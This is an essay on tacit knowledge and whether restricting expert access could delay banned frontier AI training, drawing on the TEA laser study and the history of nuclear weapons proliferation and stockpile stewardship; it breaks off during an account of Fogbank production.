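# Tacit knowledge in frontier AI training, and whether restricting experts could slow its spread

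## What is tacit knowledge, and what would it mean to uninvent a technology?

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people have not written down, and perhaps cannot, and that they pass on through shared practice. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy in the mid-twentieth century. Sociologists of science have since used it to explain why laboratories often fail to reproduce each other's work from published descriptions. It entered the debate about disarmament in 1995, when the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that part of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons is tacit, so the weapons could be uninvented. They reasoned that if the people who design and build them stopped and trained nobody, this knowledge would disappear, and a later generation could not rebuild the weapons just by following the surviving documents.

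The same argument might apply to the most capable AI models. Governments that feared such models could agree to ban training beyond some level, and they would then have to deal with anyone who ignored the ban. They could control the chips, or they could control access to the people who know how to train the models. How much controlling access to those people would achieve depends on what they know that others can't look up.

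### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi's best-known statement of the idea is that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example, in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), is the cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have an entirely wrong theory of how she does it. Recognising a face is similar. The British police of the time assembled likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but the result was still only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, was unsure even when shown still photographs of his suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

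In Polanyi's explanation, someone exercising a skill attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. A batsman who looks at his bat, for example, spoils his stroke. A teacher's words therefore cannot convey the whole skill, and the pupil has to learn the rest by trying. Polanyi thought medical students' textbook knowledge of symptoms was useless until they had learnt to apply it at the bedside.

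He also accepted that study can put some of a skill into words, as when researchers film an athlete and identify the separate movements. "Tacit" therefore covers both knowledge that nobody has yet put into words and knowledge that nobody ever could. The difference matters for containing a technology, because knowledge that is merely unwritten stays scarce only until somebody writes it down.

Polanyi had political reasons for liking the idea. According to Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he feared that governments would take over the planning of science, and held that tacit knowledge was too personal for a state ever to possess. Yet the same idea might now help states to control experts.

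### The laser that nobody built from the papers

Harry Collins, a sociologist then at the University of Bath, studied how tacit knowledge spreads. His 1974 paper *The TEA Set* examines a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure (TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric"). Electricity passing through gas at that pressure tends to arc instead of spreading evenly, and nobody had previously announced a gas laser that worked above about half an atmosphere. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 but kept the laser secret until announcing it early in 1970. The device was not large, the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

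In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved somebody going to work at the other laboratory for a time. One visit was often not enough, and people who failed after coming home rang up or went back. The informant also had to have built a laser. On two occasions people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one, and both attempts failed.

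Collins explained in a Physics Today *Q&A* (2021) what the readers of the articles were missing. The wire joining a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (it resists rapid changes in current) for the laser to fire. A circuit diagram shows that wire as a line with no particular length, so people working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up from it. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen others do.

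The experts did not always know which details mattered, either. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another group found the machining impossible. A second British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that this lack of communication wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

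Collins studied one device and a handful of laboratories, and he thought that a new, experimental field showed his point unusually well. He did not claim that contact was strictly necessary, since a laboratory might reinvent the laser. A British defence laboratory and a French one came close to doing so, and were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. For someone designing a ban, those two matter about as much as the laboratories that failed. The study is good evidence that copying the laser from papers did not work, but it does not show that outsiders could not build one.

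The waits can be much longer than six months. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) follows a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating. Physicists in Moscow had reported very long ringing about twenty years earlier, and nobody in the West matched the result until the summer of 1999. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow group succeeded only after he visited a second time. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, though Western physicists also half suspected that the Russians had special crystals or that their results were wrong.

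### Published, secret and tacit

The laser story includes published knowledge, trade secrets and tacit knowledge, the three kinds that matter here. The Canadians' first journal article, of June 1970, is published knowledge, open to anyone with a library. It is also explicit knowledge, meaning knowledge in words, equations, code or diagrams that a reader can copy without meeting the author. A trade secret is explicit too, but its owner withholds it. One laboratory showed a visitor roughly what its apparatus looked like but would not reveal how it used the apparatus to damage mirrors, which a sentence or a sketch might have explained. The placing of the capacitor was tacit for as long as builders copied it from each other's lasers without knowing why it mattered. "Know-how" means everything needed to do the work that is not published, including both trade secrets and tacit knowledge.

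In practice, it is hard to tell knowledge that cannot be put into words from knowledge that people simply have not shared. A Canadian scientist told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let others do it, so some of what looked like inexpressible skill was information that scientists had chosen to withhold. Collins later listed five kinds of knowledge that pass between people during a laboratory visit, including knowledge that had been deliberately concealed and knowledge that had gone unshared because the expert did not realise the visitor needed it and the visitor did not know to ask.

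The distinction between trade secrets and tacit knowledge matters for control because an employee can give away a trade secret in one email, and nobody can take it back. Passing on tacit knowledge takes time in the same room, or at least repeated contact with someone who already has the skill. Restrictions on where people work and whom they teach therefore affect the spread of tacit knowledge much more than the spread of secrets.

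### Black-boxing

Scarce skills also stop being scarce, and the usual example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA many times. Dennis recounts that in its early days each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands", who had the training and experience to get the reaction to work. Today a laboratory buys a machine and trains its staff to use it, and nobody has to have studied under Kary Mullis, who invented the technique. Black-boxing means building a skill into a tool that others can buy or download and use without having the skill. It can happen fast. Firms began packaging PCR for hospitals, forensic laboratories and researchers when it was only a few years old, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards. The grant funded work by two sociologists who later published a full account of how the technique became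 routine, *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique* (Jordan and Lynch, 1998).

The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, changed in the same way over a longer period. Dennis writes that in the 1930s, only people who had already built a cyclotron could build another away from Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence had invented it. The physicist Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron in Washington would work. Firms can now buy particle accelerators for industrial use.

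Packaging is one of four ways Collins thinks a difficult procedure becomes routine. In the other three, contact between scientists reveals hidden or overlooked details, better theory turns an unrecognised trick into a stated rule, or a skill spreads through a whole community while remaining tacit. Controls on experts would obstruct the routes that depend on personal contact, but they would do little to stop somebody from working out a rule independently and nothing to stop the spread of a tool already on sale.

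### Making a frontier model

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input text to guess what comes next. The weights start out random, so the first guesses are worthless, and training adjusts the weights to improve them.

Engineers first gather trillions of words of data, mostly text and code. They remove duplicates and low-quality material and decide how much of each kind to keep. In pretraining, the network predicts this data fragment by fragment, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. A large run lasts weeks or months and uses tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The chips must exchange results constantly, and they break down often enough that keeping the run going takes dedicated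 work. "Compute" means both the amount of calculation and the chips that perform it.

Pretraining yields a model that can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a human rater or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the difficulty lies in devising tasks and scores so that a model cannot score well without doing the task as intended. Throughout, developers run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how safely it behaves, and help developers decide which of their own ideas worked.

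The main training run is the visible part of a longer process. Laboratories can't afford to try every idea at full size, so researchers train many small models and extrapolate from the results. Knowing which results will hold at a larger scale takes considerable skill. "Frontier training" means the whole process of producing a model at or near the best existing capability, including the small experiments.

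A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model or train it further without knowing how its makers produced it. An open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, is therefore a black box in much the same sense as the PCR machine. Someone who downloads it benefits from a great deal of other people's skill, but would still have to learn how to build a better model from scratch.

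### The argument in steps

MacKenzie and Spinardi's reasoning about weapons, which they supported with interviews and the histories of national bomb programmes, comes down to this:

1. Making the technology takes tacit knowledge as well as documents, materials and money.
2. People get tacit knowledge from others who have it, or by working it out again for themselves.
3. Skills decay when nobody practises them, and die out when their last holders leave no pupils.
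4. So after a long enough halt (they had in mind something like two generations) the surviving documents and hardware would not be enough to copy from.
5. Whoever wanted the technology back would have to reinvent it, which takes time and which others might notice.

Reinventing a technology would still be easier than inventing it, because everyone would know that it can work, and controls on people can't remove that knowledge. A physicist told Collins about a different laser that "if you didn't know that this laser could lase, you would never believe it".

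For AI the argument runs differently:

1. Much of the know-how of frontier training is unpublished.
2. Few people hold it.
3. A newcomer cannot quickly get it elsewhere, whether from papers, open-weight models, bought tools or AI systems themselves.
4. So keeping those few people from working for a banned project, or teaching it, would delay that project.

The conclusion depends on the step about other sources, which is easy to leave out. The AI version of the argument also omits the long halt. Nobody would have forgotten anything, and the experts would be alive, employable and perhaps still training smaller models lawfully. Because the AI version relies on trade secrets as well as tacit knowledge, it is more vulnerable to leaks and theft. It aims only for a delay, which is a more modest goal than uninvention. That fits Dennis's conclusion about nuclear weapons that a lack of tacit knowledge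 is unlikely to stop a programme, but the programme will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, and other governments can use the extra time.

### Who might train a banned model

A rogue developer is a state, firm or group that trains a prohibited model. How much a shortage of experts would hurt such a developer depends a good deal on who it is.

A state that never joined the ban can work openly, with its own universities and the specialists who already live there. The ban's members can only keep people under their own jurisdiction from helping it, and it may offer those people a great deal of money to move.

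A covert project inside a member state may have a government's resources, but it must stay secret, and colleagues may notice when a well-known specialist stops doing their usual work. Watching the experts could therefore expose such a project as well as slow it.

A defecting firm is one that trained frontier models lawfully before the ban and continues or restarts in secret. It already employs some of the key holders, the people whose know-how a new project would find hardest to replace, and it has the code, the records and staff who remember what did not work. Keeping outside experts away from it therefore achieves very little unless its own staff leave or report it.

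The other extreme is a small group using rented or hidden chips. It may have nobody who has worked on a frontier model, and would depend on papers, open-weight models, bought tools and whatever help AI systems can give. Missing know-how would hurt this group most, though a shortage of chips might well stop it first.

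## Did missing know-how slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied how the ability to make the bomb had spread, because they could not observe a world that had given it up. They reasoned that if drawings and textbooks were enough, a state with the physics, the money and the raw materials should have found building a bomb straightforward. If tacit knowledge was essential, later programmes should have had to rediscover much of it, and anyone who tried to copy an existing bomb should have ended up with something slightly different. They drew on the wartime history of Los Alamos (the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs), interviews with nearly fifty people from weapons laboratories, and the histories of later national programmes. They thought the evidence strongly suggested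 that tacit knowledge had mattered, but said it was not conclusive.

A nuclear weapons programme must make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, and design and build a weapon around it. Making the material takes reactors or enrichment plants on an industrial scale. The histories of national programmes are hard to interpret because most of the argument about know-how concerns the weapon, while most of the money and labour goes into the material.

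### Los Alamos outgrows its plans

By early 1943 physicists had the basic idea of an atomic bomb, and Robert Serber explained it, with numbers, in five lectures to the first recruits at Los Alamos. Some of his colleagues thought little else remained to be done. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining the laboratory, because once the fissile material existed the rest would be "easy and obvious". In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, guessed that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, called for 43 people, including five secretaries.

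Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from practical work that the physicists had not foreseen. They had to design one major component that they had expected to get from the Army or Navy. To help study plutonium, they hired an entomologist and other biologists who knew how to handle tiny samples. Then, in the first half of 1944, the staff discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the specks they had studied earlier, and they had to abandon their planned plutonium bomb. The replacement required branches of physics and engineering that they knew less well. Accounts credit Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in the movement of fluids, with most of the simple physical intuition the team needed for that work. The laboratory had been designed like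 a large university physics department, but it became an organisation of specialists with narrow tasks.

This history shows that nuclear physics alone was not enough. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because some of what the physicists lacked may have been in textbooks from other fields, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Nobody knew certain other facts, such as how reactor plutonium behaved, until the laboratory measured them, but scientists could then pass them on in a sentence. The amount the inventors had to learn at Los Alamos is therefore a poor guide to how much their successors could copy.

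### What designers could not put into their computer codes

By the late 1980s American weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, and they had always had first use of the world's fastest machines. If explicit knowledge could ever replace judgement in weapons design, it should have done so in the American laboratories. MacKenzie and Spinardi did their interviews between 1989 and 1991, mostly at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. They had no security clearance and discussed only unclassified matters.

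The designers described the codes as approximations. One said that nobody could write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. Designers adjusted the codes to fit the results of nuclear tests, and considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and they did not know why. They relied on judgement to decide which parts of a code to trust and whether a small change in a weapon would matter. One man tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and failed, because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

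Production also needed judgement. When a factory found a nick or scratch on a component, it sent a report to the laboratory, and somebody had to decide whether the part was still good enough. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers were handling 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. Even very detailed specifications left gaps, which factory workers learnt to fill themselves.

New designers learnt by working beside senior ones, who reviewed their proposals, often harshly. According to the interviewees, a recruit with the right background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and eighty at the peak, around 1976, while another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy. Dennis also gives ten years for training and about fifty designers,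 but he dates the fifty to the height of the Cold War, when MacKenzie and Spinardi's source thought there were more. The discrepancy doesn't much matter, since every estimate is below a hundred. These estimates include only designers. Dennis points out that the country also needed the people who machined the materials and assembled the weapons, and that they had tacit knowledge of their own. A foreign government that hired two or three designers would have acquired only part of the knowledge held in the laboratories and factories.

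These witnesses had an interest in the answer, since many people at the laboratories opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that only testing can keep judgement sound supports that position. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves. They reply that the minority at the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the codes, did not claim that codes were enough.

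That answers the worry about bias fairly well, but nearly all these people had spent their careers on weapons so highly optimized that small errors could make them fail. One source calls the physics of simpler, bulkier weapons "quite forgiving". The ten-year apprenticeship may therefore be needed for a modern arsenal but not for a first bomb.

### The countries that followed

The record of other countries concerns first bombs, so it avoids that problem. The chronology below for the first five nuclear powers is from MacKenzie and Spinardi, and the number of years each country took is calculated from their dates.

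| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | Significant personal contact with an earlier successful team | Began by trying to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

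Every country that followed the United States took longer to build a bomb, even though the Americans had started without knowing that one would work. The Soviet case comes closest to a test of copying from documents. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American design at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying it would be a safer choice than building his own team's bomb. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, since his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The engineering caused the most trouble, and in 1948 the government appointed an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy to run it. The finished device differed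 only slightly from the American one.

The repetition is imperfect evidence of tacit knowledge, though, because a team building a bomb for Stalin from stolen papers had good reason to check every figure even if the papers were complete.

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, several in central roles. Their agreement with the Americans obliged them to leave written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs helped a good deal, because he had taken documents with him and remembered unusually well from his spying. The scientists could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about how to make the parts. None of them, for example, knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The earliest plan, in 1944, assumed a staff of under 400 for all atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952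 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British also changed the design twice, so the bomb they tested in 1952 was no longer a copy of the American one. The first change came in 1950, when they decided that their planned method of assembling the bomb in flight was unsafe.

Britain is a difficult case for the view that contact with experts is decisive, because it had the most contact and still took a year longer than the country with none. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention that Britain had fewer resources for making fissile material, and that other parts of the government were unwilling to release skilled staff. These may well be the reasons, and if so, funding and priority affected the timetable more than the first-hand knowledge of the twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos.

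As far as the record shows, neither France nor China had a team from Los Alamos or a design to copy. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957 but reneged. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons specialists who came as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When Moscow withdrew them in 1960, they left behind shredded papers that the Chinese managed to read and found useful. In both countries, the reported difficulties were mostly practical problems with castings and components, not gaps in nuclear physics.

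### Livermore, Pakistan and Iraq

Livermore opened in September 1952 and is unusual because it didn't have to make its own fissile material. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon, and bad relations between the laboratories made it difficult to work together. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first left the tower that held the device standing. A third test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's first success came in March 1955, thirty months after it opened.

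The Livermore tests might have failed even with veterans in charge, because the lab had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos and had used an untried material in the hope of a smaller bomb. This weakens what otherwise looks like the cleanest evidence there is, since Livermore had the documents and materials and lacked only the experience. The foreign programmes, which were more cautious, all seem to have succeeded at their first test, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their view.

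According to American officials, Pakistan received a detailed bomb design from China but still took several years to master it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis, relying on news reports, writes that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and he thinks this barely sped Pakistan up. If the reports are right, Pakistan is a second case where a shortage of material cannot explain all of the delay. But both governments were secretive, and outsiders know little about what the Pakistani team was doing in those years or how urgently it was working.

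Iraq's nuclear programme is relevant to black-boxing because the government tried to buy as much of the necessary skill as it could. It had money, computers, a large technical workforce and a thorough collection of the open literature, and Western firms sold it much of the specialised equipment it wanted. The programme began in the mid-1970s but had not produced a bomb by the Gulf War of 1991, after which international inspectors examined it in unusual detail. They found at least five bomb designs. David Dorn, an American designer, judged them all primitive, though each improved on the one before. Another assessment called the lack of skilled people Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel". Iraq evidently still had to learn how to use the equipment it had bought.

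But Iraq had also lost its French-supplied reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981 and never came close to enriching enough uranium, so even a perfect design would not have given it a weapon in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that Iraq had not produced enough material for even one bomb.

### Material takes time too

Iraq is an extreme case of a problem found throughout the record. Apart from Livermore, every programme in MacKenzie and Spinardi's account was building plants to make plutonium or enriched uranium while its designers worked. In the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, the workforce that built the plutonium reactors at Hanford reached 45,000, and the uranium plant at Oak Ridge used more electricity in one year than Canada generated during the entire war. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude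 that nobody can say how long design alone would have taken, and they rule out any statement of the form "it takes x years to design a nuclear weapon".

So the same lack of know-how can delay a programme by years or not at all. If the reactors need four years to produce the fissile material, the designers' inexperience matters only if they need longer than that. MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing soon after the Soviet collapse, when a buyer might have found fissile material on the black market. They pointed out that a great deal would then depend on what the buyer knew. Under a ban on frontier training, a lack of compute may similarly hide every other shortage.

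A chronology of successes also leaves out the programmes that failed. Wellerstein, in *Nuclear proliferation*, counts at least eight states that acquired and tested nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2006, and says that a substantial number of others started programmes without success. Missing know-how may have stopped some of them, but so may politics, cost, diplomatic pressure or a shortage of material.

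### Knowing that it can work

Followers also knew that a bomb could be built, which secrecy could not hide. Before 1945, French, German and Soviet physicists were mostly less confident than the British and Americans that a bomb was within reach, and their governments weren't persuaded to spend enough to build one. Hiroshima proved it was possible, and the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into an all-out one. In France, many people thought the bomb was too ambitious for any country but a superpower until Britain tested one in 1952. China's test in 1964 showed that a country with little industry could build one too.

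The Smyth Report, an official American history published in 1945, also disclosed that the Manhattan Project had made two different fissile materials. Later programmes could therefore choose one and save the cost of developing both. Scientists learnt from this where to put their effort, and they needed no contact with the people who had done the work.

MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge mattered less for the step from the atomic bomb to the much more powerful hydrogen bomb than it did for the first bomb. The United States took seven years to make this step, partly because its scientists doubted whether the early designs could work at all. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, and only France, at eight, was slower. The inference is reasonable, but these countries already had experienced weapons teams by then, which could also explain their speed.

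### Learning the trade somewhere else

People can also learn relevant skills outside nuclear weapons work. Civilian nuclear engineers learn to handle and machine the same materials, and they use similar methods to calculate how chain reactions behave. People who work in munitions or mining learn about explosives.

Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) found that states which built a bomb, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own young scientists abroad, usually for civilian nuclear training, and then brought them home. South Africa is her main example. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and a future head of its Atomic Energy Board worked on a German reactor programme. After 1991 the United States paid for projects to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills.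 Carrigan reports that the projects made slow progress, but that the feared exodus to rogue states never happened. Meanwhile Russia was training hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. She thinks governments watched for departing experts but gave too little attention to the foreign students they were training.

Recruitment may have happened on a small scale. Dennis cites a 2011 International Atomic Energy Agency report as suggesting that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach a specialised skill. One teacher in a narrow field is consistent with Carrigan's "almost never", and a headcount of emigrants would miss this kind of help.

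Carrigan also gives an example of how a programme can learn such things unaided. Iran had plenty of information about building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of its machines were destroying themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced them. Carrigan estimates that the mistake probably delayed the programme by weeks. Someone from a working plant might have prevented it in a minute, but weeks is not long in a national programme. The total delay depends on how many such mistakes there are and how many a team can work through at once.

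### The Nth Country Experiment and the cruder bomb

All the well-documented programmes treated their first bomb as a step towards a better arsenal, so they may have done more work than was strictly necessary. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained fissile material could make a crude weapon with ordinary equipment. Teller dismissed the idea, and Taylor later signed a more cautious analysis, which concluded that the work would need experienced people from several specialities. Nobody is known to have tried. MacKenzie and Spinardi couldn't rule out a quick route, and their newspaper article notes that South Africa had taken short cuts to some extent.

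The closest thing to a test of the design half of the problem was an experiment at Livermore in the 1960s. The laboratory wanted to know how far an "Nth country", the analysts' term for whichever state might get the bomb next, could go using public information. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified American documents, has published the fullest account. In spring 1964 Livermore assigned two recent physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could accidentally reveal information through facial expressions. They chose the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it was the more interesting problem. After about three person-years of work they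 had a complete design, which they believed would work without a test.

If their design was workable, three beginners did on paper in three years what supposedly takes a decade of apprenticeship. Fulton, the State Department official who arranged a briefing on the results, called the design workable in *Briefing on Nth Country Study* and told colleagues that the results had fairly serious implications for arms control. Dobson recalled much later that James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the project's report, had told the team that their bomb would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

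Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks people have made far too much of the experiment. Censors have removed nearly everything from its report that would show whether the design worked. In the passages that remain, two Livermore reviewers write that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the team's numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein has no evidence that the experiment failed either, and he calls his guess of a few kilotons at most a hunch. A newly declassified report on the project's later briefings, which the National Security Archive published in 2025, is some evidence against his view. In it, Frank tells officials that the experiment was a success, though censors removed his reasons.

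The team also had easier conditions than a real Nth country would have had. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when the team wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary took the description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. Experienced designers therefore replaced experiments that a country on its own would have had to carry out, probably with a few failures first. The team built nothing, and their report assumed factories, workshops and a plutonium plant costing about $60 million, with several hundred employees.

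Dobson thought their big advantage over the wartime scientists was that "we knew it could work". The experiment supports the view that a few able people who know a bomb is possible can get a long way towards a crude design by reading. It provides no evidence about manufacture, where the Soviet and British teams had their worst difficulties. But it does weaken MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that designing a first bomb depends on long apprenticeship, which already relied on evidence from people who built much more demanding weapons.

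### Friction

MacKenzie and Spinardi allow for most of this in their conclusion. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction in a physical system, which slows things down and may add some stability. They also thought the existing nuclear powers might lose some of their skill just by ending tests. Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower".

Such a delay is useful mainly if others can detect the effort and respond. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that, with open borders and capable intelligence agencies, somebody would probably notice an attempt to rebuild an abolished arsenal before it succeeded, especially if the builders had to make fissile material again. American intelligence followed South Africa's covert programme in reasonable detail, although the programme was relatively small.

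MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore wanted governments to work on know-how as well as on fissile material and the interests of states and scientists. Control over fissile material was the most familiar of the three, and it needed urgent strengthening because the Soviet stockpile was insecure. In 1995 they thought that policy had concentrated on materials alone, perhaps because materials are physical. Changing interests, which they called "translating" them, a term from sociology, meant changing what states and weapons scientists want so that neither sees a reason to start again. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had argued that only nations convinced they were safer without the bomb would stay without it. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed but doubted that verbal persuasion alone would be enough. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes a similar view and lists the erosion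 of tacit knowledge alongside changes to the materials, institutions and meanings that hold a weapons complex together.

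## Does know-how vanish when practice stops, and do individuals or organisations hold it?

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992, so its experience since then is a partial test of whether skill survives without practice. The country kept its arsenal, laboratories and a large budget, so this was far from the two-generation halt MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. But Americans gave up one demanding activity completely and had to find another way of doing a second.

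### After the last test

They stopped running nuclear tests. In 1996 President Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions, which the Senate refused to ratify in 1999, but he wanted to keep the ability to resume testing. In 1993 he had ordered the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the weapons laboratories, to stay able to carry out an underground test within 24 to 36 months. Ritchie describes how the laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, held training exercises there, assessed their readiness every year and maintained a list of retired colleagues they could call back. By 2017 the department was allowing only 6 to 10 months for a simple test with some rules waived, but 60 months for a test to develop a new capability.

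Outside specialists were much less confident. A 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the government would struggle to meet its own deadlines because the test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and most of the equipment was no longer in use. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that the process "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". Geoffrey Steeves of the US Air Force listed 15 specialities that a test requires, including drilling, containment and nuclear chemistry, and argued that the country no longer had the expertise to bring them together.

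These are predictions, and a government in a hurry might do better than they suggest. Still, by these accounts the skill decayed despite a presidential order supporting it and a supply of living experts. Exercises and a list of retirees were apparently a poor substitute for doing the work.

Maintaining the warheads went differently, because the government paid for a new kind of practice. Earlier designers had learnt by building a device, exploding it and comparing the result with what they expected. Under the Stockpile Stewardship Program, scientists study ageing weapons with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) calls this the "virtual" period of weapons science. Its problems included interpreting test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s, and converting old two-dimensional computer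 codes into three-dimensional ones.

It is hard to say whether the newcomers learnt as much. Some critics thought the programme was unlikely to replace the knowledge that tests had provided. In the 1990s official reviews found that the laboratories had trouble filling senior posts and that staff had few chances to practise the full range of design and production skills. A test explosion would be the obvious check, and without one it is difficult to tell designers with sound judgement from those who merely trust their computer codes.

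### Sims's objection

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, thinks MacKenzie and Spinardi gave the designers too much weight. Factory workers and other specialists have tacit knowledge too, and Sims argues that the weapon also depends on how well all these communities work together, a skill he calls transactional knowledge.

For example, factories reported scratched components to Livermore. The designer needed some idea of what the factory could achieve to decide whether a part was good enough, and factory staff needed some idea of which flaws were worth reporting.

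Sims therefore thinks that know-how changed form after 1992 more than it vanished. He and Christopher Henke describe stewardship as "sociotechnical repair", meaning work that holds a system together in a crisis. According to Ritchie, the laboratories adopted stewardship as their new purpose, built expensive new facilities, and reorganised themselves around modelling and simulation. Sims and Henke emphasise how much effort it took just to keep the warheads essentially unchanged.

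No single retirement can destroy this know-how, so it looks more durable than MacKenzie and Spinardi thought. But transactional knowledge may be easier to lose in one respect, because all the parties have to be in practice at the same time. The US government could presumably still hire drillers and nuclear chemists today, but it would have much more trouble finding people who had run a nuclear test together.

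### Fogbank

Nobody has tried to revive nuclear testing, but the United States had to revive production of Fogbank, a material used in some American warheads. The government will not disclose what it is or does. The fullest official account is the Government Accountability Office's audit for Congress, *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs the weapons complex.

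The plants that made Fogbank in the 1980s shut down in the 1990s, and contractors dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 NNSA began refurbishing the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, and needed a new supply of Fogbank. By then almost everyone with expertise in making it had retired or left, and the agency had kept few records of the process.

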